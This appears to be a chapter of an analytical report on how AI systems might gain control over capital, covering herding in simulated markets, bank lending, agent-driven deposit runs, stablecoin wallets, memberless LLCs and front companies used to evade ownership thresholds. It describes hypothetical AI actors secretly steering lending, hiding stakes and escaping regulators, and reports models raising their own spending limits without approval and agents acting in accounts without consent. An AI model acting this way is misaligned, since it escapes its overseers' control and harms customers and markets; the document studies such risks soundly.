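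Owners' instructions can create some variety in how AI systems act. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock exchange and told language models to act as different kinds of investor, such as bargain hunters and trend followers. The models kept to these roles well enough that prices often moved towards the shares' real value, though there were also bubbles. Copies of a single model can therefore take opposite sides of a trade if their owners give them different instructions. If most owners simply ask for the best return, their instructions will create less variety.

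Central banks are now running an experiment that addresses the question more directly. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published details of a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models work as portfolio managers. The researchers want to find out what makes the models act alike, whether they make a crisis worse and how they compare with programs that follow fixed rules. The project was still under way in November 2026.

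### A run on a simulated fund

Selling together does the most harm when each investor has a reason to withdraw before the others, as in a bank run. Suppose 100 people each have $100 in a fund whose assets will grow by 10% in a year. Anyone who withdraws today receives $100, but the fund gets only 80 cents for each dollar of assets it sells in a hurry. It must sell $125 of assets to pay one person, and the people who stay bear the $25 loss.

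If 10 people leave, the others end up with about $107 each and are glad they stayed. If 50 leave, the others end up with $82.50 each and would have done better to leave too. Staying becomes the worse choice once 27 people leave. It makes sense for each person to do what they expect the others to do, so the same healthy fund can survive or collapse depending on those expectations.

*Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, tests AI investors in a game of this kind. Some used Q-learning and others were language models. The Q-learning investors coordinated well, but when the fund's assets could fail, too many of them withdrew their money, even when the fund's prospects were strong. This bias may resemble the one that Dou and colleagues found, because leaving pays a known amount while staying depends on luck, and after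 a few bad results a program could stop choosing to stay, even in later rounds. The paper's longer summary reports only that Q-learning investors are biased towards leaving too early, which makes the fund more fragile.

The language models behaved more as economic theory predicts and withdrew from healthy funds less often. But their predictions of what the others would do differed, so they coordinated less well. This made their behaviour hard to anticipate when the fund was neither clearly sound nor clearly in trouble, which is when a supervisor would most want to anticipate it.

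Neither kind of investor behaved like a single actor with a plan. The Q-learning investors came closest, but by acting alike they destroyed value in a fund they owned. If one AI had controlled all 100 accounts in the example, it would have left the money where it was and collected the 10%.

### What central banks fear and what they know

Breeden warned in her June 2026 speech that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives had drifted. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. It also said that shared technologies and suppliers were linking financial firms more closely.

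*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, thought AI agents could harm that system even if every agent worked as intended. Inspecting each fund's AI separately would then miss the problem. Earlier that month, committee member Jonathan Hall had warned that AI trading agents might also collude, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

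Two Federal Reserve governors have raised similar concerns. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* covers a speech of 16 November 2026 in which Michael Barr said that reliance on AI models could lead to herd-like trading, and that programs that teach themselves could manipulate markets. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) gives one reason, which is that many traders might use a few models trained on overlapping data.

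A few days earlier, the Federal Reserve had published a survey in which 87% of its contacts named AI as an important risk to the financial system. CNA lists their worries as cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies and a slowdown in those companies' profits. The survey is therefore weak evidence that AI traders will act alike.

Cook took a more balanced view a year before Barr's speech. She cited research in which fast trading programs that reacted to the same signal made prices less accurate and more volatile, but also studies in which programs with similar trades helped prices adjust to news without raising volatility. Acting alike helps prices reach the correct level sooner when the shared conclusion is right, but it does damage when that conclusion is wrong or when investors have borrowed so much that they have to sell regardless of their views.

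Theory gives some support to the more worried view. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a mathematical model to argue that AI makes existing weaknesses worse, including heavy borrowing and a shortage of cash. The AIs in their model use common data and react quickly, and each has more reason to sell when the others are selling. A crisis would then unfold faster and do more damage. They explain how this could happen, but a model of this kind can't establish how likely it is.

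Few financial firms have given AI enough authority to test these predictions. In the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the firms that answered every question had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. Business Quarter reports that 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), only 105 firms completed the full survey and the results don't represent the whole sector. The 2% is therefore about two firms. Even including future plans, fewer than 10% expected agents to carry out trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

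Neither Breeden nor Cook cited a market disturbance caused by similar AI agents. The concern rests on simulations, theory and the behaviour of older trading programs. That is enough to justify central banks' current experiments, particularly since the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says the risks could rise quickly as firms adopt more advanced AI.

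### Moving a market and steering it

Funds that act alike can have a lasting effect without intending to. If a widely used model rated every coal company slightly too low, those companies would find it a little harder to raise money for as long as the funds kept using the model. A shared bias like this could matter more than a sudden crash, because no crisis would prompt anyone to look for the cause.

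An actor with a goal would also change its methods when they failed. Suppose an AI's goal was to make a carmaker close a factory. It might first sell its shares in the carmaker, but other investors might buy them. It could then buy shares and vote against the directors who wanted to keep the factory open. If that failed too, it could offer a rival money to undercut the carmaker. A thousand funds that merely disliked the carmaker would stop after selling, and many would buy the shares back once they looked cheap.

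But someone else could steer those funds. A trader with access to the same model can show it hundreds of invented news stories to see which ones lead it to sell a share, then bet against that share and publish the most effective story. If 1,000 funds each respond by selling $10 million of the share, the trader has caused $10 billion of selling and may have risked only a few million. The funds would lose money and might replace the model afterwards, but an actor that could do this even occasionally would need far less capital of its own to move prices.

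## Controlling credit, deposits and payments

A bank also lets its owners direct far more money than they have put in. A fund that starts with $10 billion can buy $10 billion of shares, or somewhat more if it can borrow, whereas a bank that starts with the same amount can make more than $100 billion of loans, because it funds most of them with deposits it creates.

### How a loan becomes a deposit

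Loans like the baker's $100,000 for new ovens create most of the money in the economy, as McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014) explain in *Money creation in the modern economy*, an article for the Bank of England. To see what limits this lending, suppose that the baker's bank is tiny:

| | At the start | After the loan | After she pays for the ovens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the bank has** | | | |
| Reserves | $1.0m | $1.0m | $0.9m |
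| Loans | $9.0m | $9.1m | $9.1m |
| **Who funds it** | | | |
| Depositors | $9.2m | $9.3m | $9.2m |
| Owners | $0.8m | $0.8m | $0.8m |

When the bank makes the loan, both sides of its balance sheet grow by $100,000, because the baker owes the bank that amount and the bank owes her the new deposit. The new money disappears as she repays the loan.

To pay for the ovens, the bank needs reserves, which are the deposits that banks hold at the central bank. The oven maker has its account at another bank, which wants to be paid in reserves. *Money in the modern economy* (2014), by the same three economists, describes cash, bank deposits and reserves as three kinds of IOU. The bank can't create reserves itself, because only the central bank can issue them.

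If all banks lend at the same pace, their payments to one another roughly cancel. A bank that lends faster than the others has to attract deposits or borrow reserves, and both cost money. A bank with a tenth of a country's deposits can expect about $90 of every $100 it lends to move to other banks, because most of the people its borrowers pay have accounts there. With 60% of deposits, it would lose only about $40. An AI that set the pace of lending at all of a country's banks would hardly face this limit, so it would have more power over credit than the same banks have when they decide separately.

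### What $10 billion of capital supports

Capital requirements would still limit such an AI. If a bank's owners must fund at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, $10 billion of their money supports up to $125 billion of those assets. Riskier assets get higher weights. An ordinary business loan usually counts in full, but American rules have long counted most well-secured home loans at half their value, so the same $10 billion could support $250 billion of those loans.

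Real banks lend less than this because international standards add a buffer of 2.5 percentage points to the 8%, which lowers the $125 billion to about $95 billion. The largest banks need still more capital. Regulators can also loosen the rules. Lofchie's *FRB Governor Decries Bank Deregulation and Weakened Supervision* reports that the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr criticised recent cuts to large American banks' capital requirements. If a requirement fell from 8% to 7%, $10 billion would support $143 billion.

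The same arithmetic makes a bank more fragile than a fund. A fund that lost 4% could carry on as before, but a bank that lost 4% on $125 billion of loans would lose half its owners' money and have to raise new capital or shrink to $62.5 billion.

Borrowers and the central bank set the remaining limits. Nobody has to take a loan, and a bank that pushes credit on people with no good use for it will lose money. When the central bank raises interest rates, fewer people want loans. McLeay and colleagues conclude that the amount of money in the economy ultimately depends on central bank policy.

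Buying control of banks is a cheap way to direct money. A tenth of the world's bank assets is $19.1 trillion. If shareholders' equity funds 7% of that, a rough assumption, the equity is about $1.3 trillion, and just over half of it would cost less than $700 billion at book value. That is less than Elon Musk's fortune, whereas a tenth of the world's listed shares would cost $15.2 trillion. However, good banks usually sell for more than book value, and a buyer of a large stake in a bank needs regulators' approval.

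### Choosing who gets a loan

A lender can influence a company without owning any of its shares. Business loans usually come with covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below four times yearly earnings. If the company breaks one, the lender can demand its money back or ask for changes. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi, 2012) found that 10% to 20% of the American companies it studied from 1996 to 2008 reported breaking a financial covenant in any given year. After a breach, companies invested less, bought fewer other firms and were more likely to replace their chief executive.

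Refusing credit hurts small firms most. In *The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions* (2014), Gabriel Chodorow-Reich compared American companies whose banks were hit harder by the 2008 crisis with those whose banks were healthier. Small and medium-sized companies with weaker banks had more trouble borrowing and cut more jobs. He found no clear effect at the largest companies, which can sell bonds or turn to another bank. An AI that directed one bank could therefore cut off credit to a town's restaurants, but probably not to a carmaker unless it also influenced most of the other lenders the carmaker could turn to.

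Favouring friends is easier, and bank owners have often done it. Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Guillermo Zamarripa found in *Related Lending* (2003) that about 20% of Mexican banks' business loans in the 1990s went to people and firms connected with the bank. These borrowers paid interest rates about four percentage points lower than other borrowers and defaulted more often.

Many countries now limit such loans. Under international standards, a bank may lend at most a quarter of its core capital to one group of connected borrowers, so a bank with $10 billion in core capital could lend such a group $2.5 billion. The rule works only if supervisors know which borrowers are connected. If an AI secretly directed fifty companies through different owners, each could borrow $2.5 billion, for a total of $125 billion.

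Lending can also pay for control of other companies. Suppose a friendly firm wants to buy a rival for $10 billion and has $4 billion. If the bank lends it the other $6 billion, the firm can buy the whole rival, and the loan uses only $480 million of the bank's capital.

The most dangerous use of lending is to raise the value of the bank's own collateral, which is whatever a borrower loses by failing to repay. Suppose a bank lends up to a fraction L of the value of people's shares, and they spend the loans on more shares. If each dollar of buying raises the shares' total value by M dollars, an initial rise of $1 billion grows to:

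total rise = $1 billion / (1 − L × M)

With L at 50% and M at 1, the shares gain $2 billion. With M at 1.5, they gain $4 billion. When M reaches 2, which seems reasonable for the whole stock market, the formula gives no upper limit, and only a shortage of capital or willing borrowers would stop the rise. Meanwhile, the bank's books look excellent because the collateral is worth more than the loans. When the lending stops, the same process runs in reverse.

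AI companies already have a milder version of this problem. Chip makers and other large suppliers have invested more than $100 billion in AI laboratories and cloud companies, which use the money to buy chips from them, according to Infobae's report on a speech by Barr, *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). Barr said these companies would eventually have to replace the money with revenue from customers. People are making these investments, and some may pay off, but the suppliers' sales look stronger while they continue.

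### John Law's system

John Law, a Scottish gambler and economist, came closer than almost anyone to controlling a country's finances. By early 1720 he ran France's main bank and its largest company, managed most of the public debt, and was about to fix the price of the company's shares.

Louis XIV died in 1715 after decades of war, leaving the state with debts of around 2 billion livres. Lenders had good reason to distrust the state. According to EBSCO's *Financial Collapse of the John Law System*, the Crown had regularly devalued its coins to shrink its debts, and had done the same to its paper money.

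Law opened a private bank in May 1716. It promised to redeem its notes in coins of a fixed weight, which made the notes safer than the king's coins. The government soon accepted them for taxes. In 1717 he founded a company to trade with French Louisiana. Investors could pay for its 500-livre shares with government debt, then worth much less than its face value. The Crown took over the bank at the end of 1718 but left Law in charge.

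The company then absorbed France's other overseas trading companies, and bought the right to mint coins and collect many of the country's taxes. In the autumn of 1719 it agreed to lend the king 1.6 billion livres at 3% so he could repay creditors, most of whom had been earning about 4%. These creditors needed somewhere else to put their money, and Law offered them new shares:

| Date | New shares | Price of each, in livres |
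|---|---|---|
| August 1717 | 200,000 | 500 |
| June 1719 | 50,000 | 550 |
| July 1719 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| September and October 1719 | 324,000 | 5,000 |

Buyers could pay for the last shares in ten monthly instalments, so they needed only 500 livres to begin. The bank also lent its notes to people who offered shares as collateral. The share price reached about 10,000 livres in January 1720, the month Law became finance minister. All 624,000 shares were then worth more than 6 billion livres, about three times the debt that Louis XIV had left.

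The system worked for a while because each part helped the others, and no single step was obviously foolish. The bank's loans raised the share price, and the rising price persuaded the king's creditors to exchange safe but unreliable promises for shares. The exchange gave the company 48 million livres a year in interest from the king, which made the shares look safer. The state also paid less interest than before.

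But the shares cost too much for what they earned. Law promised a dividend of 200 livres per share for 1720, which is a return of 2% at a price of 10,000. Government debt had paid 4%, and at that rate the same dividend would justify a price of only 5,000. Some shareholders began selling their shares and buying gold, silver and land.

In March 1720 Law ordered the bank to buy and sell shares at a fixed price of 9,000 livres, so shareholders who wanted to sell could now make the bank print the money to pay them. Buying back a third of the shares would have taken almost 1.9 billion livres. The quantity of notes rose from roughly 1.2 billion livres in February to more than 2 billion in May, and shop prices rose steeply. The government had already forbidden people to keep more than 500 livres in coins, to stop them from exchanging their notes for metal.

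On 21 May the government announced that it would gradually cut the value of the notes by half and the price of the shares to 5,000 livres. It withdrew the decree within a week because people were furious, but few of them trusted the notes again. Law fled France in December.

Velde (2003) concludes in *Government Equity and Money* that Law, for strategic reasons, supported the shares at too high a price, and that this caused uncontrolled money creation. France ended up with about as much public debt as before.

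The Hunt brothers ran out of cash to support the price of silver, while Law could print as many notes as he needed to support his company's shares, so the notes lost their value. An AI that directed an ordinary bank would be closer to the Hunts' position, because it couldn't print reserves and people who sold it shares could move their deposits to other banks. Greater intelligence might not have been enough to rescue Law's scheme. A cleverer operator might have supported the shares at 5,000 livres or let the price fall, but by then much of France owned shares that had cost more than that, and Law needed those people's support.

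### What AI decides in banks now

AI has helped banks choose borrowers for decades. Barr (2025), in *AI and Central Banking*, mentions a 1997 speech in which another Federal Reserve governor described its use in consumer lending. Those programs mostly estimate how likely someone is to repay, and the bank decides what to do with the estimate. Large banks are now exploring AI agents for their financial models, but Barr said AI developers still struggled to make decisions legally precise, explainable and repeatable.

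Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's largest banks use generative AI, which writes text or code, according to a Brussels Times report on Christine Lagarde's October speech. Most of these uses involve little autonomy. The figure includes banks that use a chatbot to summarise documents, so it shows how many banks could hand lending to AI without finding a new supplier, but it is weak evidence of how many have done so.

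A bank that let AI make its lending decisions would be taking a risk nobody has measured. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund told a European Central Bank conference that models which work well in normal times may behave differently when defaults rise (Adrian, 2026). Supervisors may also be unable to find out why an AI refused a loan. But AI could also make credit fairer in some ways. Koranyi and Canepa report that better analysis could help banks lend to people and firms they now turn away.

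A company can influence lending across a country through its software, without owning any banks. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys American home loans, has run a program called Desktop Underwriter since 1995. A lender enters an application, and the program reports whether Fannie Mae would buy the loan. In July 2017 Fannie Mae changed the program to accept more borrowers whose debt payments took up between 45% and 50% of their income. Lenders across the country could then approve people they would have refused a month earlier. People at Fannie Mae made that decision and announced it, but an AI that adjusted such a rule by itself might change as many loans with no announcement.

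### When customers' agents move the deposits

AI can also influence banks through their customers. In *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, given in Milan on 16 November, Barr (2026) warned that customers' AI agents could empty a bank faster than it can respond. Until now, a customer has had to order each transfer. An agent could notice a better interest rate elsewhere or a sign of trouble and move the money at once. Infobae reports that Barr spoke of runs that develop within minutes, before banks can raise cash or regulators can step in.

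People can already withdraw deposits quickly with their phones. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, a total of more than four fifths of the bank's deposits. In 2008 Washington Mutual, a larger bank, lost about $17 billion in roughly ten days before the authorities closed it.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits and can raise $20 billion in cash in a day. If AI agents control 30% of the deposits and all withdraw them that day in response to the same warning, the bank will be $10 billion short, even if its borrowers are repaying every loan. International liquidity rules typically assume that households withdraw only 5% to 10% of their deposits during 30 days of stress, based on the behaviour of people, most of whom don't move their money.

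Agents could also hurt a bank without causing a run. Banks profit from customers who leave money in accounts that pay little interest. If a bank pays 1% on $100 billion of deposits while other accounts pay 4%, it saves $3 billion a year because its customers don't move their money. If agents persuaded customers holding half of those deposits to demand 4%, the bank would lose $1.5 billion of that saving. Savers would be better off, but the bank would have less profit to add to its capital and could make fewer loans.

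*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) gives reasons not to expect such runs soon. These include technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Many people won't give software access to their savings, and banks can cap how much a customer transfers in a day. Inertia becomes a weaker obstacle over time, though, because a customer has to overcome it only once, when installing the agent.

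Deposit insurance is probably the stronger protection. The United States insures deposits up to $250,000 per person at each bank, so an agent managing $20,000 has no reason to withdraw it from a failing bank, however quickly it reads the news. Silicon Valley Bank was unusual because most of its deposits were above the limit. Well-designed agents might make banks safer by ignoring false rumours. In the *Ex Machina* experiment, language models withdrew from healthy funds less often than simpler learning programs did.

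According to EconoTimes, Barr also said that major banks have already found AI agents trying to act in retail accounts, with no way to verify that the customer had authorised them. He didn't name the banks or say how often this happened, so it could be rare or routine. He wants banks to verify a customer's consent for each action. That would also slow a bank run, since people would have to approve the transfers, but it would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

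### Agents with their own money

An AI agent may not need a bank account to hold money, because it could use stablecoins. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Whoever has the secret key to a wallet can spend the tokens in it, and a program can use a key as easily as a person can.

Agents already make small payments this way. With x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website can respond to an agent's request with a price. The agent pays in stablecoins and gets what it asked for, usually within seconds. Chainalysis, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, has counted more than 138 million AI-initiated payments through x402, according to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten*. Most were tiny payments for computing or access to AI models.

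If the payments averaged $1 each, they would total $138 million, only about 0.2% of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The total value of all stablecoins passed $300 billion in October 2025, which is less than 0.2% of the world's bank assets. Nobody can reliably say how much of that agents hold, because the public records show wallets but not who or what controls them.

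The limits on agents' spending look weak. BTC-ECHO reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models with wallets from Circle, a large stablecoin issuer. Nine of the models could raise their own spending limits without a person's approval. The experiment can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use, but a limit that the agent can change provides little protection. The limit has to be somewhere the agent can't access, such as the issuer's own systems.

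Stablecoins would give an AI more independence than power. An issuer is supposed to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens, so $10 billion of reserves supports only $10 billion of stablecoins, far less than the $125 billion that a bank could lend. Issuers can also freeze tokens in a particular wallet, and Circle and its larger rival Tether have done so at the authorities' request.

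Stablecoins also depend on the banking system. Silicon Valley Bank held $3.3 billion of Circle's reserves when it failed, and Circle's dollar stablecoin briefly traded at about 87 cents. The stablecoin recovered after the American government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

### Owning a bank, running its software or directing its customers

An AI that controlled a bank's owners could choose the bank's managers and lending policy, and keep the profits. Ownership gives the most complete control but is the most visible, because supervisors inspect banks and want to know who owns them. Competition also limits a single bank's power, because other banks can lend to good borrowers it refuses.

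An AI could run the lending software at many banks at once without needing any capital. Suppose that banks with a tenth of the world's bank assets use the same AI to approve loans, that half of those assets are loans and that the banks replace a fifth of the loans each year. The AI would then help allocate about $1.9 trillion a year. If it shifted 1% of that towards companies it favoured, they would get $19 billion, and no single loan would have to look strange.

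The bank could still discover the bias if the favoured companies repaid less reliably than others, but that might take years, especially if the difference was small. A supplier would also need permission to sell its software. According to The Brussels Times, Lagarde described how an American export order in June 2026 led an AI provider to suspend two advanced models, which abruptly cut off European users. A bank that couldn't lend without its AI would be in serious trouble if that happened, so banks have a reason to keep staff who can handle lending themselves.

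An AI that directs depositors' money has no say over individual loans, but it can threaten to move the deposits to another bank. If one company's agents managed 30% of a bank's deposits, the bank's managers would pay close attention to that company's requests, which might include higher interest or a loan to one of its partners. Banks already have a similar problem with brokers who bring them large amounts of deposits and can take them away, and American rules restrict weak banks' use of such deposits. The threat works only while customers let the agents act, and customers might object to losing their mortgage offers or payment cards because of a dispute between the company and the bank.

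Lending software seems the likeliest of these routes, since banks have a commercial reason to buy it and no one needs to acquire a company. It would give the AI more influence over small borrowers than over large companies, which have other ways to raise money.

### The lender that can't run out

A central bank can create unlimited reserves in its own currency, so no private actor can outspend it. If depositors take $30 billion out of a sound bank, the central bank can lend that bank $30 billion against its loans and bonds. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve offered to lend against government bonds at their full face value, even though rising interest rates had pushed the market price of many of them below that. Banks eventually borrowed more than $160 billion through the program.

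Authorities can also take a bank away from whoever controls it. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank the morning after the $42 billion run, and the American deposit insurer took it over and replaced its chief executive. In the euro area, the European Central Bank can withdraw a bank's licence. Once this happens, neither the owners' legal rights nor an AI's skill at choosing loans offers much protection.

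A central bank can support borrowers directly if banks won't. When companies struggled to borrow in March 2020, the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds. Many companies could sell bonds again within weeks, before the Fed had bought any, and it eventually bought only about $14 billion. If an AI tried to cut off credit to large companies, a central bank could reverse much of the damage with a believable promise to buy their bonds.

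A central bank may not be able to lend quickly enough to stop a run, however. It needs to check collateral first, and many payment systems close at night or at weekends, while a run by AI agents could begin at any hour. Banks can prepare by agreeing with the central bank in advance which loans they would pledge. A central bank also can't create foreign currency. In 2008 European banks needed dollars, and the Federal Reserve had to lend foreign central banks more than $500 billion.

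Unlimited money is also a poor remedy for biased lending. Lower interest rates encourage lending in general, so an AI could continue to favour some companies over others. A central bank would need to notice the pattern before it could act, and a small bias spread across a thousand banks wouldn't look like a crisis. If the central bank created enough money to make up for what the AI withheld, it could cause inflation, as Law did.

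No independent authority in Law's France could stop his bank, because he ran the institution that issued the money. Modern central banks are separate from the banks they supervise, but they use AI too. Barr said in 2025 that the Federal Reserve was using it for writing, coding and research, and exploring how it could strengthen supervision. If a bank used a model to choose its loans and the supervisor used the same model to check them, both could miss the same mistake.

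## Laws, governments and rivals as limits

Bank supervisors can take a bank away from its owners overnight, but they have no such power over most other companies. An AI-directed actor would therefore have more freedom if it bought factories, shops and software firms instead of banks. It would still need a legal way to own them and a government that tolerated it, and it would have to compete with rivals that also had AI.

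### Can an AI own anything?

A legal person can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. People and companies are legal persons, but no major legal system treats an AI as one, so whatever an AI earns belongs to someone else.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that an American company could give software most of what it lacks. He first proposed this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), after Bitcoin had made it easier for a program to do business without a bank. His method relies on the limited liability company, or LLC. The members who own an LLC run it under a private contract, the operating agreement, and can put almost any rules they like in it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

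1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers the program, and any machines it needs, to the LLC.
4. The person resigns, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The company can then own property and sign contracts, and nobody inside it has the authority to overrule the program.

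The fourth step is the controversial one. Under the model law behind more than twenty states' rules, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) that the operating agreement can change or remove that limit, and New York's law allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

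Matthew Scherer disputes this in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer's main argument is that the statutes define an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, so a company without members stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same law describes when a company without members can continue.

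Bayern seems right that the wording leaves room for his method. But lawmakers probably wrote these clauses to give people time to find a new owner, for example after a death, and a judge could easily decide that "such other period" doesn't mean forever. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

If judges rejected the method, Bayern has others. Two LLCs could each become the other's only member. Or an LLC could have 1,000 members who don't know one another, with a rule that 990 of them must agree to any change. If the founder paid 20 of them to always vote no, the other 980 could never change anything. Only one state would have to allow such a company, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of its home state.

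LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. He expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison a program. He also thinks governments could hardly regulate them, since a company can quickly move its legal home to wherever the rules are loosest.

Several American states have since changed their business law to accommodate companies that run entirely on computer code, according to *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021). But Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws may not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person in that method is the company, not the AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would come closer to stopping it, because it would also bar AI systems from owning property and serving as a company's managers or directors.

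In the best-known cases, American courts have ruled that an AI can't be the inventor on a patent or the author of a copyrighted work, but those rulings interpret patent and copyright law and don't settle who may run an LLC. Legal scholars are debating what status more advanced systems should have. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) contrasts fictional personhood, the kind companies have, with a legal identity of the AI's own.

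A company without members matters less for control of capital than the attention it gets suggests. A human owner who never overrules the AI gives it nearly the same freedom without a novel legal structure, and Bayern says that one cooperative person would be enough. But an owner could change their mind and dismiss the AI, which nobody could do in a company without members. Such a company would still start with only the money someone gave it, and it would have to obey regulators. If someone sued it, it would have to hire a lawyer or lose by default.

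### The thresholds a growing investor meets

Most AI-directed actors could simply buy shares through an ordinary company with human owners. As their stakes grew, they would reach a series of legal thresholds. Here are the main ones in simplified form:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a stake in a listed company | Above 5% of the voting shares | From 5%, or less in some countries, and again at higher levels |
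| Offering to buy out the other shareholders | No general federal requirement | Each country sets the level, often 30% or a third of the votes |
| Getting approval for a stake in a bank | Usually from 10% | From 10%, and again at 20%, 30% and 50% |
| Reporting a deal for merger review | Above about $134 million, unless the stake is passive and no more than 10% | When control changes hands and the companies' sales are large enough |
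| Limits on commodity futures | 25 farm, energy and metal contracts | Farm products and the most heavily traded other contracts |

The American disclosure rule applies to anyone who can decide how to vote shares or when to sell them, even if someone else owns them. A firm whose AI managed its clients' shares would therefore have to disclose its stakes. But disclosure doesn't stop anyone from buying more, and the largest asset managers already hold stakes of more than 5% in thousands of companies.

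Merger review can stop a purchase, but the EU's rules apply only when someone gains control of a company, so an investor could buy 10% of every airline in Europe without a review. Neither the United States nor the EU limits how much of the stock market one investor can own. The United States does limit how many futures a trader can hold near delivery, generally to no more than a quarter of the supply available, which would make it much harder to corner silver as the Hunt brothers tried to.

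The rules for banks are the strictest. Regulators examine where a buyer's money comes from and whether the buyer is fit to run a bank, and they can block the purchase. With some exceptions, American law also bars a company that controls a bank from owning more than 5% of the voting shares of a company outside finance. An AI-directed group that owned both a bank and the factories the bank lent to would have to sell one or the other, or hide that it owned both.

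These thresholds mostly count shares and sales, so a business that only supplies software or advice never reaches them. An AI could recommend votes to 30 competing fund managers and approve loans at 100 banks while its developer owned no part of any of them. This is probably the most important legal gap for AI-controlled capital, because selling software is the cheapest way to gain influence.

### Could front companies stay below the thresholds?

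An actor might split its stakes among companies that seem unrelated. Investors who act together have to add their stakes together, so this is illegal if it conceals a common plan. But regulators first have to discover the plan.

The 8,691 large listed companies in Bua and colleagues' data are worth an average of about $13.8 billion each. At that value, six front companies could each buy 4.9% of the same company for about $680 million. Together they would hold 29.4%, which can be enough to choose the board if a quarter of the other votes go the same way.

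The actor would find this much harder to repeat across 1,000 companies, because the stakes would cost about $4.1 trillion. If it used the same six fronts every time, each would hold about $680 billion of shares, and journalists and regulators would want to know who was behind them. If it used six new fronts for each company, it would need 6,000, each with a bank account, a tax return and someone to sign for it. An AI could handle that paperwork cheaply. But investment managers with more than $100 million of American listed shares have to publish their holdings every quarter, so thousands of unknown firms with suspiciously similar histories would appear in public records.

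Some contracts make splitting unnecessary. Archegos, the family investment firm of the trader Bill Hwang, built enormous positions in a few companies through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client whatever a share gains. The banks bought the shares, so Archegos didn't have to disclose a stake, and each bank saw only its own part of the total. When the shares fell in March 2021, the firm couldn't pay and its banks lost more than $10 billion. Swaps gave Archegos no votes, so an actor that wanted control of a company would need another method. But the case shows that one investor can hide a very large position from sophisticated banks with every reason to look.

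Ownership registers would catch only some front companies. LoPucki wrote in 2018 that governments, particularly in the United States, couldn't tell who controlled the companies they registered. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their real owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. EU countries keep registers of the people behind companies, usually those who own more than 25%. An EU court ruling in 2022 ended automatic public access to these registers, though banks and authorities can still search them.

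Banks also have to find out who owns or controls a company before they open an account for it. A company without members would have trouble with these checks because it would have no human to name. The checks might also expose fronts that all got their money from one source, since money is harder to disguise than a name on a form. But they wouldn't catch six firms with genuine owners who all followed the same AI's advice, because every name on the forms would be correct. The owners might never have agreed to act together, so it isn't clear that the law would require them to count their stakes together.

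### Stopping trades and seizing assets

Governments can act quickly when they believe something has gone wrong in a market. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Trading stopped at the 7% threshold four times in March 2020.

Breeden suggested in June 2026 that research could explore a mechanism to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she made no firm proposal. She thought it unlikely that humans could approve every action an AI agent takes. If she is right, markets would have to rely more on automatic stops.

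A trading stop that applied only to AI would be difficult to design. The exchange would need to know which orders came from AI, and many would come from people who had asked an AI for advice. If AI traders were doing most of the buying when prices fell, removing them would make the fall worse. A trading stop also wouldn't affect what anyone already owned, so an actor with 30% of a company would still have 30% of its votes.

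A more drastic option is for governments to freeze the assets. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Russia couldn't get them back despite having nuclear weapons. An AI-directed fund would be easier to freeze, because custodian banks hold its shares and obey court orders and sanctions.

When the United States sanctions an actor, the sanctions automatically cover any company in which the actor owns at least half, but not companies it merely controls. If the actor held a pyramid of companies through stakes of just over half at each level, the sanctions would cover them all. If it controlled each company with a 25% stake, officials would have to identify and name the companies one by one.

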